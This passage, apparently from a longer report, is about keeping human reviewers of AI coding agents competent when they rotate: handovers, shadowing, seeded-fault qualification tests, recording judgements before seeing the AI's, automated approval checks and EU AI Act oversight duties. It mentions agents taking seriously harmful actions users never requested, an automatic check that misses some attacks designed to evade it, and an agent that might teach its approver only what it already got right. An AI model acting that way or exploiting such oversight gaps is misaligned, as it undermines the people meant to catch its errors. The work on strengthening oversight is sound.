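Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. The changes in the last two rows were small enough to be chance. The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the programme, so something else may have improved at the same time. But harm that better communication couldn't have prevented stayed about the same, which makes healthier patients or better general care a less likely explanation. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals.

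A later study in 32 hospitals found a 47% fall in reported harm linked to handovers, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Study* (2022). That figure deserves less weight than the earlier study's results. ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022) explains that the trainee doctors reported the harmful events themselves, whereas researchers in the earlier study had actively looked for errors. Handovers took no longer in the earlier study, but the later project took extra work from outside teams, who coached the hospitals and reviewed their figures every month.

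A reviewer handing over AI approvals could use much the same structure. They would say which projects are riskiest, what the agent does in each, which requests are unresolved and what to do if a known problem comes back. The successor would then explain it all in their own words. This should work best between qualified people, as in a hospital, where a handover gives a few facts about a patient to someone who already knows medicine. A domain novice who is told to watch for changes that weaken the password checks may not recognise one.

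Reviewers can also build some of their knowledge into the agent's settings. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly use coding agents. One constantly updated a file describing the project for the agent, and considered it their most important asset. Another kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Such rules stay in place after the reviewer who wrote them leaves, and they work even if the successor doesn't know the reasons for them. Mistaken rules also stay in place, so whoever adds a rule should record the reason for it.

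### Shadowing, pairs and inherited blind spots

A period of overlap lets a newcomer learn from real cases before their own decisions count. Successors at the largest audit clients probably do this already. In the model of term length, a newcomer's competence rises from 0.40 to about 0.60 in two months. If people learned as quickly by watching as by doing, which is optimistic, two months of shadowing would raise the catch rate on a reviewer's first day by half. With one-year terms, the organisation would pay for 14 months of reviewers' time every 12 months.

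Overlap can also pass the predecessor's blind spots to the successor. Suppose an agent's requests often come with a warning about an outdated component. The old reviewer looked into it once, found it harmless and has ignored the warning since. On the successor's second day, the old reviewer tells them that everyone ignores it. Months later the same warning appears for a component that really is dangerous, and the successor ignores it too. Without the overlap, the successor might have asked what it meant. Similarly, Federsel suggested that gradual handovers may be one reason new audit partners bring less of a fresh look than new audit firms.

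To preserve some of that freshness, the newcomer could go through a batch of recent approvals alone before any shadowing, list everything that looks odd, and then discuss the list with the predecessor. Most of these oddities will have innocent explanations. The exercise takes a few days of two people's time and has the newcomer re-examine old decisions, which new auditors seem to do well.

An organisation could also measure whether blind spots are being passed on. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a ratio for testing whether the system that writes software and the one that checks it fail on the same cases. Adapted to two reviewers, it would be:

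ratio = share of faults both miss ÷ (share the first misses × share the second misses)

Suppose two reviewers separately examine the same 100 seeded faults and each misses 40. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both miss about 16 of the same faults, and the ratio of actual to expected shared misses would be 1. If they both miss 30 of the same faults, the ratio is 30 ÷ 16, or about 1.9. Some faults are hard for everybody, so even reviewers who had never worked together would usually have a ratio above 1. It is therefore more useful to compare successors who shadowed their predecessor with successors who didn't. Few organisations could write 100 realistic faults for one handover, but they could combine results from several handovers.

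If two people review every item, the organisation can replace them one at a time. In the slow-decline version of the term model, a newcomer catches 40% of faults on the first day, while a partner six months into a term catches about 66%. If their mistakes are unrelated, they catch 80% together, compared with 64% for two newcomers. But the newcomer may just agree with the partner, much as the accounting students avoided questioning a more experienced executive, so both should record a verdict before they talk.

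Pairing reviewers doubles the number of reviews, so it suits rare and serious decisions. For example, the European Union's AI Act will require at least two competent and trained people to confirm certain identifications made by an AI system before anyone acts on them, according to Blue Note Logic's *Deployers's obligations*.

### Qualifying reviewers with seeded faults

The organisation can test whether a successor is ready, which a handover doesn't show, by giving them practice requests, some with planted faults. It can then let them start approving real requests only if they catch enough of the faults without refusing too many sound requests.

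A short test isn't very reliable. If a test contains 20 faults and the pass mark is 14, a reviewer who would catch half of such faults in the long run has a 6% chance of passing, and one who would catch 80% has a 91% chance. With only five faults and a pass mark of four, those chances become 19% and 74%.

Flaws planted to test reviewers shouldn't come from the AI system whose work they review. Ghanem recommends planting flaws independently, then comparing how often a reviewer misses them with how often the reviewer misses the system's own. A reviewer who misses more of the system's own flaws tends to overlook the same things the system does. A test made only of the system's typical flaws couldn't reveal this because it would have no independent flaws for comparison.

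After the reviewer starts work, the organisation can hide further faults in the real queue, which Mitchell and colleagues suggest as a way to notice fading attention. Comparing the results with the entry test could also separate competence from independence. People who know they are being tested presumably pay full attention, so an announced test roughly measures competence. The hidden faults measure the everyday catch rate. If a reviewer catches 80% of the faults in the test and 48% of equally difficult faults in the queue, their independence is 0.48 ÷ 0.80, or 0.60, which is the figure used in the break-even rule.

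Writing convincing seeded faults takes an expert's time, and a fault that a reviewer approves must not take effect. Anthropic's trial with 1,053 testers avoided that second problem by changing only the text on the screen. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could reuse to judge performance, and that people may start working to score well on the measure. A reviewer who learns what seeded faults look like may catch all of them but few other faults.

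### Judging before the AI explains

To prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, Mitchell and colleagues also advise people to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Ghanem argues that a person who reads the machine's verdict first is no longer an independent check on it.

Experiments give only partial support to having reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Participants in the eardrum study by Hedman and colleagues recorded a diagnosis first, and still gave up about half of their right answers when the invented AI disagreed. The experts who scored teaching videos before seeing the AI's scores rarely moved towards the false ones, but often failed to object to them. A recorded first judgement at least lets the organisation see when a reviewer was right and then gave way. But recording one takes time, and Mitchell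 and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

Recording a first view does little for newcomers who have none. They need evidence that doesn't come from the AI, and Dhanorkar and colleagues found that even skilled developers often go without it. Thirteen of the 17 participants had been programming for at least seven years. One said they usually had to trust the model about a software library they had never used. Another had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding nothing that looked wrong. A senior engineer rotated onto an unfamiliar codebase would be in a similar position. Interviews can't measure how many faults developers miss this way, and 12 of the participants worked for the same company as the researchers.

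One participant gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. Their agreement may be weak evidence that the work is correct, because, as Ghanem points out, models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models, which found security weaknesses in at least 62% of the programs and broadly the same errors across models.

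Tools that check code against fixed rules, or prove mathematically that it meets a specification, don't share those habits, but they find only the kinds of fault they are set up to check for. A newcomer can also compare the agent's summary with the raw log of what it did, or run tests that somebody else wrote. One of the developers even said that nobody would need to read the code if people reviewed every test and took full responsibility for them. Reviewers would then need expertise in designing tests rather than in reading code. This would help rotation because a veteran can leave good tests for later reviewers to use.

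### An AI that teaches and quizzes its approver

John Schulman has proposed that an AI teach and quiz the person whose approval it needs. This would supply missing knowledge when the reviewer needs it, so a newcomer would gain more than a veteran. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a December 2023 talk, Schulman called the idea preliminary and flawed. He expected pressure to drop it because it would slow work down, and he thought regulators might use approval requirements to protect jobs from automation.

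Another objection is that the reviewer learns the case from the AI under review. The agent that changed an online shop's delivery charges in three places and missed a fourth would teach and test the newcomer on only those three, so the newcomer could get full marks and still approve the faulty change. Schulman was imagining AIs that basically do what people intend, so deliberate deception was not his main concern, but even an honest AI passes on the gaps in what it knows. A good mark might make things worse by raising the newcomer's confidence, as the tidier display did in the experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.

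The objection is weaker for general background. If an agent explains how import taxes work, the newcomer can check the explanation against a textbook, and an error in it is unlikely to concern the same point as the flaw in a particular request. The objection is strongest for the agent's claims about the action itself, such as which parts of the code it affects. New auditors face the same problem with what a client's managers tell them, and they deal with it partly by comparing the company's records with replies from its customers.

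A safer version would let the AI teach the background but have someone else write the quiz. Some questions should have answers that the lesson doesn't contain, such as where else the shop calculates a charge. The quiz writer could also show the approver two versions of the proposed action, one with a deliberately planted fault, and ask which should go ahead. Preparing this would take an expert hours, so it is practical only for a few important decisions. Neither version has been tested in a trial. The debate experiments give some reason for caution, since people who questioned a single AI adviser ended up no more accurate than before.

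### Leaving routine approvals to software

Asking people to approve fewer commands could also reduce the harm from inexperience. In Anthropic's trial, the automatic check blocked all but six of the dangerous commands that the testers refused, so requiring both approvals would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Developers protecting their own projects might add more than these testers did, but a reviewer's experience probably matters little when an automatic check also screens the commands.

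Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in the result. It also reports figures from real sessions that its safety system had already flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users mostly choose their own mode, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different work.

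The check isn't reliable enough to be used alone where mistakes would do serious harm. Even after improvements, it missed 7% of the artificial attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had designed to get past it. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

When software handles routine requests, people can focus on fewer, larger decisions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then reviewing all its changes together. But automation can lengthen the queue for these larger reviews. Anthropic reports that business users of the automatic mode produce about 25% more pull requests. With the same number of reviewers, that would leave a fifth less time for each pull request.

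Newcomers also lose practice when software handles routine approvals, because those approvals teach them what normal requests look like. If software handles 95% of requests, someone who would have seen 1,000 in their first month sees 50, most of them unusual. Mitchell and colleagues connect this with the irony of automation, Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

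Handling fewer requests should slow a reviewer's habituation as well as learning. In the model, if both depend only on the number of requests a reviewer handles, halving that number doubles the best term, from about one year to two when scrutiny declines slowly. The real increase would be smaller, because friendships with the agent's team and updates to the AI don't depend on how many requests a reviewer sees.

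An organisation can replace some of the lost practice by having newcomers judge a sample of requests that the software has already decided. Their mistakes then do no harm, and the organisation can plant a few faults in the sample to check whether they are learning. This takes some of the time that automation saved, so a busy team will be tempted to skip it.

### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act will set a legal minimum for competence for some approvals. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to have competent, trained and properly supported overseers. Article 14 mainly covers the design of these systems, which must let overseers notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and override or disregard it.

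Neither article applies yet to high-risk systems, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed both. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* gives systems that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness as examples that need careful classification. Systems in use before those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Ordinary software development isn't among the high-risk uses the Act lists, so most approvals of coding agents will probably fall outside these rules.

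The Act doesn't say how much competence is necessary. The amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), left the wording of both articles unchanged but relaxed a separate duty to train staff in using AI. Organisations must support that training but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Technical standards could eventually supply the details, but by October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

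These articles neither require nor forbid rotation. But Article 26 applies to whoever holds the duty at the time, so an organisation that changes its reviewer four times a year must be able to justify four appointments. IAPP reports that many teams point to an organisational chart as justification. A record of how each person did on seeded faults would be far better evidence, but hard to produce for a domain novice with a day's training.
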